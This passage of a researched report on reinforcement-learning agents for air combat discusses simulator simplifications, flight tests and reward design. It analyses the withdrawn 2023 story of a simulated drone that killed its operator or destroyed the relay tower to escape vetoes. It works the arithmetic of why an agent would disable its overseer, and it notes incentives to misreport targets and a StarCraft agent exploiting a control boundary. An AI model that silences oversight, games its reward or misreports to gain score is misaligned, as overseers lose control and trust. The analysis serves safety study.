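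An agent that relied on knowing exactly where its enemy was would have kept that advantage in the 2023 flights. The crewed F-16 manoeuvred against it, but did not try to hide, jam its sensors or deceive it. *Search* lists the errors those sensors would add. Radar warning receivers give false alarms, radars can misjudge distance and speed, and infrared cameras can lose a target against a sky with little contrast. Without GPS, an aircraft's estimate of its position may drift by 0.8 nautical miles an hour or more.

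Search had a reason to emphasise the gap, because he was presenting his own training program, which was designed to make sensors easy to change. There was also a good reason for the gap. New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors* explains that engineers often feed a test aircraft simulated data so that they can work on one problem at a time. As a result, the flights provide little evidence about the idealisation that mattered most in the Trials.

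### Live sensors on the X-62A

The Air Force began to close this gap in April 2026, in a test programme called HAVE HEAT. The X-62A carried Lockheed Martin's Legion Pod, which tracks other aircraft by their heat, and an agent used the pod's data to steer towards a T-38 jet trainer. According to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026), the aircraft flew 27 intercepts in eight flights. The Air Force and the company did not announce the results until 4 August (D'Urso, *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*, 2026).

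These flights are the best public evidence so far that an agent on the X-62A can work without being given its target's exact position. But Lockheed Martin built both the pod and the agent, and it reports the number of intercepts without saying how many attempts failed. An intercept means flying into a good position relative to another aircraft, which is easier than winning a dogfight, and the company does not say whether the T-38 tried to escape. It also does not compare the flights with the agent's results in simulation.

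With the equipment now available, the same agent could fly the same intercepts twice, once with the pod's data and once with the target's position sent directly from the T-38. Any loss of performance with the pod's data would then come from the sensor, not from the aerodynamics, the opponent or the safety rules.

Kohler reports in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* that a parallel programme, HAVE HOLIDAYS, tested an outside supplier's agent and improved safety rules meant to keep an autonomous aircraft within its operating limits. The next stage of the X-62A upgrade will add RTX's PhantomStrike radar and modern data links.

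### From one aircraft to a fleet

The X-62A is a single, unusual aircraft, but the Air Force and DARPA have also modified ordinary F-16s, under a programme called VENOM, so that a pilot can switch between human and AI control. *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s* (Stassis, 2026) reports that simulation work dated back to 2024, piloted flights began in June 2026 and an agent first controlled an aircraft a month later. Pilots remain in the cockpit throughout. DARPA (2026) announced the flights on 16 July and said that the modification kit required no change to the F-16's core software.

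DARPA will use these aircraft in Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR), the successor to ACE, which is about fights between several aircraft beyond visual range. Search describes the research problem as incomplete information, uncertainty and conditions that change over time, all of which ACE's dogfights largely avoided. Valpiani, who managed AIR until July, said many hard questions remained about the performance and trustworthiness of combat AI in the confusion of modern warfare. His successor, Lieutenant Colonel Patrick Highland, told Shephard that the tests would move from single aircraft to groups (*AI-controlled F-16s advance towards autonomous multi-aircraft operations in US*).

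The Air Force also wants to use the results in its collaborative combat aircraft, uncrewed jets that will accompany crewed fighters. Defense Daily's *X-62A VISTA Used AI For Practice Air-To-Air Intercepts* reported in August 2026 that the service might soon choose between designs for the second batch. The announcements about the X-62A and VENOM give no figures comparing simulation with flight for these jets or for the F-16s.

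Uncrewed aircraft will also lack a protection that every flight described here relied on. A pilot in the X-62A could disengage an agent that behaved in a way its simulator had not predicted. A collaborative combat aircraft has no one on board to do this, so it will depend on a remote operator's link or on software like Singletary and colleagues' filter, whose guarantee is limited by the accuracy of its model of the aircraft.

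## Agents trained against simplified missiles and radars

An agent wins a dogfight by pointing its aircraft at the enemy. Beyond visual range (BVR), where the aircraft may be tens of kilometres apart, the outcome depends on missiles, which can fly for minutes after launch. The agent does not steer them, and whether they reach their target depends on equations that the simulator's designers wrote, often from public data.

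*Autonomous Agent for Beyond Visual Range Air Combat* (Dantas, Maximo and Yoneyama, 2023) describes an agent planned for a Brazilian Air Force simulator. The agent can patrol, commit to a target, fire, support its missile with radar data until the missile's own seeker switches on, break away from an incoming missile, or abort. Every tactic except patrolling depends on how the simulator models missiles and radar.

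### How a simulated missile flies

BVR Gym is an open-source training environment built by Edvards Scukins and colleagues at the Swedish aircraft maker Saab and the KTH Royal Institute of Technology. It runs on JSBSim, the flight dynamics software used in the AlphaDogfight Trials. The agent chooses a heading, an altitude and a throttle setting. Sun and Tan (2026), who wrote a newer environment of the same kind, report in *BVR Sim* that BVR Gym fires the missiles automatically.

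BVR Gym's missiles steer by proportional navigation. Scukins, Klein and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning Based Situation Awareness for Multiple Missiles Evasion*, give the rule as

a = N · V · λ̇

where a is the sideways acceleration the missile commands, V is the speed at which it closes on the target, λ̇ is the rate at which the line from missile to target rotates, and N is a constant, usually between 3 and 5. If the line does not rotate, the two are on a collision course and the missile flies straight on. If it rotates by 0.01 radians a second, about half a degree, with a closing speed of 1,000 metres per second and N equal to 4, the missile turns at 40 metres per second squared, or about 4g.

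The rule sets the missile's direction, and its motor and the air set its speed. In Sun and Tan's simulator, leaving out gravity, the speed v along the flight path follows

m · dv/dt = T − D, with D = ½ρv²CS

Here m is the missile's mass, T the thrust, D the drag, ρ the air density, C a drag coefficient that depends on the Mach number, and S the missile's frontal area. The mass falls while the motor burns. After burnout T is zero, and the missile loses speed for the rest of its flight.

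Scukins and colleagues end a simulated shot when the missile hits, misses, or becomes too slow to intercept the aircraft. They record the closest distance between the two, with zero meaning a hit. The defender's software receives five numbers describing the defender's own flight and five describing the launch: how far away it was, in what direction, at what height and speed, and how long ago. It does not receive the missile's current position. A real defender often would not know that position either, because a missile can fly without emitting any signal while the aircraft that fired it sends it updates.

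### Running from a missile that flies too low

Many long-range missiles climb after launch and coast through thin air. A simulator that uses proportional navigation alone leaves out the climb, so its missiles lose speed too quickly. Turning around and running, the simplest evasive manoeuvre, gains the most from this error. The numbers in the following example are invented.

A missile has just burnt out at 1,200 metres per second, and the target is flying directly away from it at 300. With constant air density, the missile's speed after a distance x is

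v = v₀ · e^(−kx), with k = ρCS / 2m

It gains on the target only while it is faster, so it can catch the target only if the target's lead is less than

L = (1/k) · [ ln(v₀/u) − 1 + u/v₀ ]

where v₀ is the missile's speed at burnout and u the target's. For these speeds the bracket is 0.64. The quantity 1/k is the distance over which the missile loses 63 percent of its speed. The air at 12,000 metres is about half as dense as at 6,000, so a missile that spends its flight at the greater height loses speed about half as fast.

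| Missile's path | 1/k | Longest lead it can overcome | Target with an 18 km lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays near 6,000 metres | 20 km | 12.7 km | Escapes; the missile gets no closer than 5.3 km |
| Coasts near 12,000 metres | 40 km | 25.5 km | Hit after about 34 seconds |

An agent trained against the first missile would learn that it can keep advancing until the missile is 13 kilometres away and then turn away. Against the second, it would have to turn when the missile was twice as far away. The calculation leaves out the longer path of a climbing missile and the time the target needs to turn, so the real difference would not be exactly a factor of two.

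Sun and Tan simulated two shots of an AIM-120C5, an American medium-range missile, at an F-16 flying straight about 30 kilometres away. With proportional navigation alone, the missile hit after 36 seconds at Mach 1.35. With multi-stage guidance that included a climb, it hit after 28 seconds at Mach 1.71. The guidance also differed in other ways, so the climb explains only part of the gain. Sun and Tan call the comparison a qualitative sanity check because the detailed flight records were no longer available. The missile that Scukins and colleagues simulate does climb in mid-flight.

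Simplified missiles can also make a good tactic look worse than it is. In Sun and Tan's formula, drag depends on the missile's speed and the density of the air but not on how hard the missile turns. A real missile slows down when it turns hard, which is one reason pilots weave. An agent in this simulator would gain less from weaving than a real pilot would, and might never learn it. Such an agent would be missing a useful defence, but it would not be exploiting the simulator.

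### A missile with a 25-second life

In *Learning-Based Multi-Stage Strategy for a Fixed-Wing Aircraft to Evade a Missile*, Niu, Zhou and Xiong (2025) simulated a missile that flies at a constant speed between 800 and 1,400 metres per second, can turn at 40 to 50g, and destroys the aircraft if it gets within 10 metres. They chose the constant speed to imitate a missile that saves part of its fuel for the end of its flight. They based the 25-second length of each test on how long such missiles operate.

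The simulated F-16 uses three policies. When the missile is more than 8 kilometres away and well off the aircraft's tail, the first policy turns the aircraft away from it. The second then flies straight away from the missile and speeds up. Within 8 kilometres, the third turns as hard as it can, so that the line between missile and aircraft swings faster than the missile can follow. Across all test conditions, with missiles first detected 5 to 15 kilometres away, the aircraft survived 80.89 percent of the time. It survived 85.06 percent of the time when detection came beyond 8 kilometres, which implies about 71 percent for closer detections if the distances were evenly spread.

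Earlier detection gives the aircraft time to turn and accelerate. It also brings the end of the test nearer. An aircraft already flying directly away survives without dodging if its lead over the missile is greater than 25 seconds times the difference in their speeds.

| Missile speed | Lead needed at 280 m/s | Lead needed at 470 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 800 m/s | 13.0 km | 8.3 km |
| 1,000 m/s | 18.0 km | 13.3 km |
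| 1,400 m/s | 28.0 km | 23.3 km |

Every test begins with the missile at most 15 kilometres from the aircraft, so the time limit can only protect aircraft from the slower missiles. If an aircraft flies at 350 metres per second with an 800-metre-per-second missile 12 kilometres behind it, the missile is 750 metres away when the test stops, still at full speed and less than two seconds from a hit. The test apparently counts this as a successful evasion.

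Niu and colleagues intended the aircraft to use up the missile's operating time, so the tactic was not a surprise. The policies probably did not learn to exploit the 25-second limit, because training episodes could run for 37.5 seconds and the second policy was rewarded for heading and speed, not for reaching the end. Running the same tests for 40 seconds with a missile that slows down would be an easy way to find out how much the survival rate depends on the limit. A real missile would lose speed well before its battery died, so the simulated missile's constant speed makes running away look less effective than it is. The time limit makes it look more effective, and the two errors may partly cancel.

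The third policy may also have exceeded the F-16's 9g limit. Its reward favours a bank angle of 85 degrees with the nose level, and holding height in a turn at that angle takes 1/cos 85°, or 11.5g. Niu and colleagues let the policy move the control surfaces directly, so that a flight controller would not restrict it, and none of the three rewards penalises g-force. The policy may instead have stayed within 9g and lost height, about 100 metres in the first ten seconds. If it exceeded 9g, a real F-16 could not perform some of its escapes.

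### What the agent knows about the enemy

A simulator's missile model determines what a shot can reach, and its radar model determines who can shoot first. Of the 22 studies that Pierron and Lahire compare, ten concern combat beyond visual range. Three of these ten model no radar. Three simulate radar for warnings, lock-on and missile guidance but let each agent see its opponent at all times, and only four also simulate detection. The code for six of the ten is not public, so nobody outside those teams can check how the simulated missiles and radars work.

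The survey describes these ways of limiting what an agent sees:

| Study or simulator | What the agent knows about enemy aircraft |
|---|---|
| Early studies in WUKONG, a closed Chinese simulator | Everything; radar matters only for lock-on and guidance |
| BVR Gym | Always visible, but missiles disappear from view after launch |
| B-ACE, an open simulator for team fights | Everything inside a radar cone, nothing outside it, and no sharing of enemy positions with teammates |
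| Bae and colleagues (dogfights) | Noisy positions inside a forward radar cone, with noise that grows with distance, plus simple rules for eyesight |
| Kong and colleagues (team dogfights) | Enemies within 20 nautical miles and inside a cone; teammates can talk only within 6,000 feet |

An agent that always sees its enemy has no reason to search for one, and tactics for hiding lose their value. One such tactic is to fly at right angles to an enemy's radar beam. Many radars pick out aircraft by the change in frequency caused by motion towards or away from the radar, so an aircraft crossing the beam can blend into the ground below. In a simulator without this effect, the manoeuvre would not break a lock, and the agent would never learn that it could lose its own lock just when its missile needed guidance.

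Pierron and Lahire collected the limitations that researchers report in their own studies and found that simplified radar and too few types of missile came up repeatedly. Many studies also match identical aircraft against each other and assume perfect communication within a team. Fights between identical sides, like self-play, cannot reveal a flaw that both sides share. Sun and Tan, whose simulator can mix aircraft types, took a policy trained only on the F-16 and flew it in four other aircraft, where it won 45.5 percent of its fights on average. The test changed the aircraft and their flight controllers but did not check the missile equations or the radar against anything outside the simulator.

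The fourth limitation on the survey's list is computing time. Sun and Tan found that their faster version simulates a one-on-one fight at 104 times real time on a desktop computer, so a single process would need about 33 days to simulate a million five-minute fights. With eight aircraft a side, the same million fights would take about 200 days.

### Advice for pilots and planners

Some of this software advises a human operator instead of flying the aircraft. Scukins and colleagues built theirs for a person who operates an uncrewed jet and may have to track several incoming missiles. They simulated 50,000 shots for each of eight escape directions, then trained neural networks on the results to predict the miss distance from the launch data. This is supervised learning, not RL. The operator sees a ring of colours around an aircraft symbol, from red for a predicted hit to green for a wide miss.

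The accuracy of a green segment depends on how well the missile was simulated. Scukins and colleagues assume that the operator's side knows the enemy's missile type well, and warn that the predictions will be too optimistic if the real missile is better than estimated. They also found that their networks were overconfident outside their training conditions. All the training shots came from 40 to 80 kilometres away. In a test with six aircraft firing from farther away, the ring showed north as safe, and the defending aircraft flew 50 kilometres north before other directions looked better. It then turned south and evaded all six missiles.

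Another test varied the launch data, for example by about a second in launch time, to see how much ordinary measurement error changed the predictions. The resulting spread lets the display show a cautious figure, such as a miss distance the aircraft will exceed with 90 percent certainty. That certainty accounts for errors in where and when the missile was fired, but not for errors in the equations that model its flight.

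AI can give similar advice before takeoff, during mission planning. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020) built a prototype to help develop new ways of using aircraft, described in the RAND study *Air Dominance Through Machine Learning*. According to the study's abstract, reproduced by the bookseller Menrva Books (2020), the prototype connected deep learning software to AFSIM, a standard US defence simulator for missions with many aircraft, sensors and weapons. The agents learned to work together in "highly simplified" missions to suppress enemy air defences, which means destroying or disabling the radars and missile launchers that protect an area. The study found that RL showed promise for such planning but also faced significant challenges.

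Zhang and colleagues conclude that rewards can change an agent's behaviour drastically and in unexpected ways, so designers have to capture risk and intent accurately. They also conclude that designers have to balance a simulation's speed against its accuracy, because transfer to the real world depends on accuracy.

Reward misspecification and simulator exploits can combine. Suppose a team consists of a bomber and an aircraft that jams radar, and the reward is +1 for a destroyed launcher and −1 for a lost bomber. Losing the jamming aircraft carries no penalty, so the agents learn to send it ahead to draw fire. The designers might object to that even in a perfect simulator, which makes it reward misspecification. If the simulated launchers also fire at the first target in range and never hold fire, the decoy works better than it would against a real crew, and that added advantage is a simulator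 exploit. The planner cannot separate the two problems without changing the reward and the launchers separately, although flying the plan in a second simulator might show that something is wrong.

Dantas and colleagues hoped that self-play would produce air combat tactics "never seen before". Novelty is a weak sign of quality here, since a tactic that relies on an error in the missile model would also be new. They also planned to let real pilots fly against the finished agent in the same simulator. Pilots might recognise an implausible tactic, but the simulator would still use the same missile model. Their paper describes a design and reports no results.

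### Few reported exploits

The simplifications are well documented, but confirmed cases of an agent exploiting one to win a missile fight are not. The limitations that Pierron and Lahire gathered include no such incident, and the clearest recent account of an agent exploiting the edge of a simulated battlefield comes from a video game.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) includes a contribution from Jakob Foerster, a machine learning researcher, about several agents trained to command army units in the strategy game StarCraft II. The agents had to learn to control individual units precisely and cooperate against an opposing army. They earned high rewards, but the team found that they had learned to run out of the area the learning software controlled. The game's built-in program, which was fairly good at fighting, then took over the units and won the battles. The researchers changed the boundary logic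 so that the built-in program could no longer take over.

This was a rule gap in the software around the game, and making the weapons more realistic would not have closed it. Simulators for missile combat have similar gaps. In BVR Gym, the software controls when missiles are fired, and in Sun and Tan's environment the simulator selects the target and weapon once the agent chooses to fire. If an opponent launches automatically under a fixed rule, an agent could in principle learn to fly just close enough to trigger a shot and then flee, until the opponent had no missiles left. This tactic would achieve little against a pilot who held fire.

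Such cases would go unreported for ordinary reasons. Most studies measure success by the agent's win rate in the simulator it trained in, where a win from an exploit counts the same as a win from skill. University researchers have no real missile shots to compare with. In the StarCraft II case, the team noticed because it watched the battles, and in a game it is obvious who ought to be in command. In a replay of a missile fight, an exploit looks the same as a correct evasion, with two aircraft turning and a missile running out of speed.

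Niu and colleagues investigated one suspicious result. Their close-range policy survived less often when the missile started 12 kilometres away than when it started at 8 or 9. This made no sense to them, because an aircraft with a 12-kilometre lead could fly level until the missile was 8 kilometres away and then do just as well. The policy turned out to bank to 85 degrees at once and was still banked when the missile came within 8 kilometres. In further tests, aircraft that began with wings level at that distance survived considerably more often, so the team trained the policy for turning away to level the wings before it handed over control. Comparing the policy with a simple strategy revealed a weakness that the average success rate would have hidden, and the same method could also help find exploits.

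### Centaur on the Gripen E

Saab (2025) announced in June that its Gripen E fighter had completed three flights with Centaur, a learned agent for BVR combat from the German defence company Helsing. With control of the aircraft, Centaur flew the manoeuvres and cued the pilot to fire. According to Helsing (2025), the agent relies on self-play RL, and the Swedish Defence Materiel Administration, which buys the country's military equipment, had contracted for the work. Airframer's *Centaur AI guides Gripen E through autonomous Baltic combat* (2025) dates the first flight to 28 May and the third to 3 June, and reports that a safety pilot was on standby.

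Accounts of the first two flights differ. Shephard Media's *Saab and Helsing hail world-first as Gripen E aircraft flies with ‘Centaur’* reports that they took place "via a simulator" and that Centaur flew in the aircraft against a crewed opponent only on the third. Saab counts all three as flights of the Gripen E. Both accounts could be nearly right if the real aircraft flew twice against a simulated enemy, as the X-62A did in 2022, but that is a guess. Felstead (2025), in *Saab achieves a first, flying a Gripen E with Helsing’s Centaur AI*, dates all three flights to 28 May.

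In the third and most informative flight, Centaur faced a real Gripen D, an older version of the fighter. Breaking Defense quotes Saab as saying that Centaur used sensor data to track the target. In the X-62A's 2023 dogfights, the AI received the opponent's position directly, so the Gripen test was closer to real combat in this respect. GovConExec's *Saab Tests Helsing’s AI Agent in Gripen E Fighter Jet* reports that, according to Saab, the trials also varied the mission's conditions and withheld essential data from the agent.

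The companies' announcements do not compare the agent's results with and without that data. They also do not give the number of engagements Centaur flew or won, or its results in the same situations in simulation. In the announcements, "successful" means that the agent flew the manoeuvres and issued the cues.

The missiles in Centaur's Gripen tests were simulated, because nobody fires a live missile at a crewed aircraft in a test, so whether its shots would have hit could only be calculated. If the missile in Helsing's training simulator flies too far, Centaur has learned to cue the pilot to fire too early, and a test flight without live missiles would not reveal the error. Such flights would also not show whether Centaur turns away from incoming missiles too late, because the aircraft would return safely either way.

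The Swedish agency could check this without publishing anything secret by running the recorded flight paths and firing cues through its classified model of the missile. According to Janes, the project team said in June 2025 that more tests would follow.

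## The 2023 story of the drone that killed its operator

Researchers have reported hardly any confirmed exploits from simulated missile combat. In June 2023, however, news outlets in several countries carried a story about a simulated drone that killed its operator for refusing it permission to attack. Colonel Tucker Hamilton of the U.S. Air Force had told the story in a talk and withdrew it within ten days, and the Air Force denies that it ran any such simulation. Simple arithmetic still explains why a drone might learn to do this, even without an error in the simulator.

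### From the talk to the correction

The Royal Aeronautical Society, a professional body for aviation, held a summit on future air and space combat in London on 23 and 24 May 2023. Hamilton was then the Air Force's chief of AI test and operations. He also headed a test group at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida and worked on VENOM, the programme to let AI fly ordinary F-16s.

Robinson and Bridgewater (2023) summarized Hamilton's talk in *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*. He warned that AI is easy to deceive and finds unexpected ways to reach its goal. In his example, a drone had to find surface-to-air missile (SAM) sites and earned points for destroying them, but a human operator made the final decision on each strike and sometimes told it not to attack. Hamilton said the drone then "killed the operator." After the trainers took points away for killing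 the operator, the drone began destroying the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

The story spread on Thursday 1 June. *It looks like the machines are already taking over* (2023), a web page from the radio station 98.7 The River, credits a Twitter user, Armand Domalewski, with picking it out of the society's write-up. *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023), by the British fact-checkers Full Fact, reproduces a widely shared tweet that told the story in five short sentences. The word "simulation" appeared only in the tweet's attached screenshot.

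The Air Force denied the story within hours. Navy Times' *Air Force official's musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral* (2023) quotes a spokesperson, Ann Stefanek, as saying on 2 June that the story was "a hypothetical thought experiment, not a simulation", and that Hamilton's remarks were probably "taken out of context" and "meant to be anecdotal". The same day, the society added a note to its page saying that Hamilton admitted he "mis-spoke", that the thought experiment came from outside the military, and that the Air Force had not tested any weaponised AI in this way, "real or simulated". At least one saved copy of the page, on the reading app Readwise, lacks the note and presents the story as a real test.

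These explanations do not fit together perfectly. Hamilton had said "We were training it in simulation", which is an odd way to introduce someone else's thought experiment. Full Fact could not find out where outside the military the idea came from. The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator Was a "Thought Experiment"* raised the possibility that a press office at headquarters might not know about an obscure test at Eglin. This became a much weaker reason for doubt when Hamilton, who headed the test group there, also denied the test.

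No one has produced a date, the name of a simulator, a second witness or a document to support the story. Channel 4, the British broadcaster, concluded that there was no evidence the simulation had taken place and strong evidence that it had not. The Air Force had an interest in denying the story, so its denial calls for some caution, but the only evidence for the test was Hamilton's account, which he has withdrawn.

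### What happened to the headlines

Some outlets corrected their headlines almost at once. Vice changed *AI-Controlled Drone Goes Rogue, Kills Human Operator in USAF Simulated Test* three times in eleven hours, according to the log at the foot of the article. Its editors put quotation marks around "Kills" on the evening of 1 June, revised the story again after the Air Force's denial, and revised it once more the next morning after the society's statement.

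The Guardian's first headline was that the drone had "killed its operator during simulated test". About four hours later the paper changed it to *AI-controlled US military drone ‘kills’ its operator in simulated test* (2023) and began the subheading with a statement that no real person was harmed. Fox News first ran a headline about a drone that "kills operator before being told it is bad", then replaced it with *Air Force pushes back on claim that military AI drone sim killed operator*. PC Gamer reversed its story in *Rogue simulated AI drone never turned on its masters after all*, although the web address still contains the original claim.

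Other outlets kept the original claim in their headlines. Task & Purpose added a correction to the end of *Air Force said AI drone killed its human operator in a simulation* but kept the headline. The most misleading of these headlines is TweakTown's *AI-powered drone kills US military official during training exercise*, which was unchanged in May 2026. The article quotes the Air Force's denial, but someone who saw only the headline would think a person had died.

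A few accounts added details that Hamilton had not given. Charles Davis of Insider wrote that the drone had instructed itself to "kill anyone who gets in your way" (*An AI-Powered Drone Tried to Attack Its Human Operator*). The Indian news site Firstpost suggested in *AI-enabled drone goes berserk, 'attacks and kills' its operator in US military test* that the drone's moves would have been fatal with live ammunition, which implies a real aircraft in flight. SeeCheck's *Did an American AI drone kill the operator?* says that Serbia's state broadcaster reported the simulated killing as fact on 2 June.

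By 5 June the story was also circulating as an Instagram video. Tuquero (2023) traced the video's claim to the summit and rated it false in the PolitiFact fact-check *U.S. Air Force didn’t conduct AI simulation in which military drone killed operator*.

Journalists have continued to use the story to introduce military AI. *The Military's Big Bet on Artificial Intelligence*, a feature reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, begins with the summit and carefully says that Hamilton "seemed to describe" a simulation. Stratton and Kehrt retell the story in more detail for The War Horse, a news site about the military. They report the denial and add that Hamilton's updated comments did not rule out such an outcome. That is correct, but it does not establish whether the test took place.

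### The operator's veto in numbers

Suppose a drone has ten missile sites to attack and earns one point for each one it destroys. The operator would refuse permission to attack four of them. A refusal locks the drone's weapon for that site. If no message arrives, the weapon stays unlocked.

Hamilton's account does not mention a lock that stops the drone from firing when the operator refuses, but the story makes sense only with one. If the drone could fire despite a refusal, it would earn all ten points by ignoring the operator and would have no reason to kill the operator. If it needed an explicit yes before firing, killing the operator would leave it with no points.

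The table compares three ways of flying the mission under three scoring rules. It assumes that the drone kills the operator or destroys the tower before any refusal arrives, without using up anything it needs later.

| What the drone does | 1 point per site destroyed | Same, with −50 for killing the operator | 1 point per approved site destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys every refusal | 6 | 6 | 6 |
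| Kills the operator, then attacks all ten sites | 10 | −40 | 0 |
| Destroys the tower, then attacks all ten sites | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Under the first rule, killing the operator earns four points more than obeying. The penalty of 50 in the second column is larger than necessary, since any penalty above 4 makes killing the operator worse than obeying. However large the penalty, destroying the tower would still earn ten points, because the penalty applies only to killing the operator and destroying the tower also silences the operator.

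A designer could add a penalty for hitting the tower, but each penalty closes only one route, and the drone could still fly behind a hill where the radio signal does not reach or switch off its receiver. Similarly, when Baker and colleagues penalized their hide-and-seek agents for approaching the walls, the penalty delayed an unwanted tactic but did not prevent it.

The third rule removes the incentive, because without a link the drone receives no approvals and its strikes earn no points. But if the operator judges each site from the drone's own report, the rule creates a weaker incentive to misreport, since the drone can earn more than six points by reporting doubtful sites as certain. The designers would then have to check the reports against something the drone does not control.

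As Hamilton told the story, the fault lies in the scoring, so it is a case of reward misspecification. Better aerodynamics or more realistic radar would leave the 10 and the 6 in the table unchanged. The story doesn't require a simulator error, though one could produce the same behaviour if real drones need an explicit yes and the simulator treats silence as a yes. The advantage would then come from this mismatch in rules and disappear when the designers corrected it.

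The incentive to attack the tower also depends on refusals limiting the score. If the drone has only six missiles, obeying still earns six points, but using one missile on the tower leaves enough for only five sites. With ten missiles, attacking the tower earns nine points, three more than obeying.

### What the simulation would have to contain

For an agent to learn this by trial and error, the designers would have had to build several things into the simulator:

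- an operator and a tower that exist as objects, within the drone's reach;
- a weapon that works against the drone's own side;
- a radio link that fails when either the operator or the tower is gone;
- a weapon that stays unlocked when the link fails;
- a mission that continues, and keeps paying points, after the operator's death.

An ordinary air combat simulator has little reason to include an operator whom the drone can kill. It models aircraft, missiles and radars, and the operator's refusal to approve a strike could simply be a signal that the software sends at certain moments. The War Zone asked why the trainers had taken points away for attacking friendly forces instead of making such attacks impossible, for instance with geofencing, which bars a drone from set areas.

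The drone would also have to destroy the tower by chance before it could learn from doing so. If an untrained drone did this once in 10,000 missions, a million missions would provide about 100 examples. In many of them, the drone would destroy the tower late in the mission, after most of the refusals had arrived, and would gain only a point or two.

Training would also have to make the agent value distant rewards. With ten decisions a second and a discount factor of 0.99, a point earned a minute from now is worth about 0.002 of a point earned now, so a drone trained that way would gain almost nothing by flying for a minute to reach a tower. If it made one decision every ten seconds, with the same discount factor, the later point would be worth 0.94 of a point now, and the detour could be worthwhile.

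A team could build such a simulator on purpose without technical difficulty. But a team that made the operator a target, let the weapon hit it and left the weapon unlocked afterwards would have a good idea of what might happen. In *US Air Force denies AI drone attacked operator in test*, the BBC's technology editor, Zoe Kleinman, reported a similar suspicion on social media, that any such experiment was more likely to have followed a planned scenario than to have involved a drone choosing its own actions through machine learning.

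Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told DefenseScoop that he first thought Hamilton was describing a discussion exercise (*What the Pentagon can learn from the saga of the rogue AI-enabled drone*, 2023). The military calls this a BOGSAT, short for "bunch of guys sitting around a table", and the participants talk through what might go wrong.

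### Why an agent would resist interruption

Vice compared the story to the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment that the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in 2003. A very powerful AI has one instruction, to make as many paperclips as possible, and it removes anyone who gets in its way, because a person who stops it would reduce the number of paperclips. Hamilton's drone is a small version of the same idea. Let L be the reward that interruptions cost an agent on average, and c what it costs the agent to prevent them. Preventing interruption pays when

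L > c

In the example, L is 4. The penalty c is zero for destroying the tower and, once introduced, 50 for killing the operator. The inequality can hold even if the agent is not hostile and has no wish to survive.

Bostrom's machine would have to understand its situation and plan, whereas a drone trained with RL would only have to destroy the tower by accident, score more, and become more likely to do it again. Hamilton said that the system "started realising" what the operator was doing, which suggests planning. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, objected to this part of the story. He told DefenseScoop that surprising behaviour in RL rarely involves an agent with some "higher-level understanding" turning on its controller, and usually comes from taking directions literally or finding hacks in the reward. His example was a program that learned to play Tetris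 and paused the game just before losing, so that it never lost.

Raising c adds penalties but leaves the drone other ways to silence the operator. Designers can also reduce L, for example by giving the drone one point for every strike the operator refuses, as if it had destroyed the site. Obeying then earns 10 points, the same as destroying the tower, so the drone gains nothing by silencing the operator.

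However, a refusal is now safer than an attack. Suppose the site's defenders have a 5 percent chance of shooting the drone down in each attack, and the drone loses 10 points if they do. An approved strike is then worth about half a point less than a refusal. The drone would score highest by provoking refusals, perhaps by proposing targets that no operator would accept.

A better remedy is to make the score reflect the reasons for a refusal. Suppose the operator refuses four sites because they are next to houses, and the drone loses a point for destroying any of them. A drone that cuts the link and attacks everything earns 6 − 4 = 2 points, while one that obeys earns 6. The drone does better with the operator than without, because the refusals protect it from losses it could not foresee.

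In general, let U be the value of a strike, which the operator knows and the drone does not. Then

E[ max(U, 0) ] ≥ max( E[U], 0 )

The left side is the average score per site when the operator allows only strikes worth making. The right side is the best average the drone can get alone, by attacking every site or none. In the example, these are 0.6 and 0.2 points.

The inequality assumes that the operator is always right. If only some of the four refused sites are next to houses and the other six sites are legitimate targets, a drone that attacks everything earns 10 points minus 2 for each bad strike. Obeying is better only if more than two of the four refusals are correct. To score strikes, the designers must also know which ones would be harmful, but an operator is needed largely because nobody can list those cases in advance.

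### Three claims that coverage ran together

The coverage mixed three claims: that the simulation happened, that an AI could behave this way, and that military drones do behave this way. Hamilton withdrew only the first. In the society's note, he said that the Air Force would not need to run the experiment to realise that this was a "plausible outcome", and that the example illustrated real problems with AI.

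Shanahan disagreed in the DefenseScoop interview. "I don't think it could have happened the way it was described," he said, adding that the Pentagon's review process for autonomous weapons would have caught anything like it. That review, under Directive 3000.09, is a good reason to doubt that such a weapon would reach service. It is a weaker reason to doubt that an agent could learn the behaviour in a simulator, where a developer would hope to find it. One of the first reactions of Emelia Probasco, a former Navy officer at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, was that "this is why we test in a simulation".

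Hamilton seems to be right on the narrower question. An agent trained for long enough in a simulator with the features listed above would probably learn how to get the extra four points. Scharre, who doubted the story, agreed that RL agents often do surprising things.

Nobody has offered any evidence for the third claim. Steve Wright, a professor of aerospace engineering at the University of the West of England, told the BBC that aircraft designers always include a second computer, programmed by older methods, which can "pull the plug" when the first does something strange. In Hamilton's scenario, that computer could enforce one simple rule: the weapon stays locked without a current approval. Destroying the tower would then end the mission. The second computer would be on board, so the drone could not escape the rule by cutting a radio link, and the rule would not depend on how the designers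 scored the training.

Michael Horowitz, then director of the Pentagon's emerging capabilities policy office, told DefenseScoop that the thought experiment should increase confidence in the department, because it meant people were thinking about such problems before even running a simulation. Shanahan was less sure it had helped, saying that the story had confirmed the worst fears of people who do not trust the military with AI and that the retraction had not changed their minds.

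The weakest point in the reassurance is the rule that a drone stops attacking whenever its link fails. The rule prevents Hamilton's scenario, but it also lets an enemy defeat the drone with a radio jammer, so designers have a military reason to let a drone carry on alone. At the same summit, Charlie Lynn of the British defence ministry's office for countering drones said that potential adversaries were already moving from drones that transmit signals to ones that operate autonomously. The War Zone similarly noted that swarms become more effective as they gain autonomy, so commanders may come to see an operator in the loop as a hindrance.

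## Finding and removing exploits before flight

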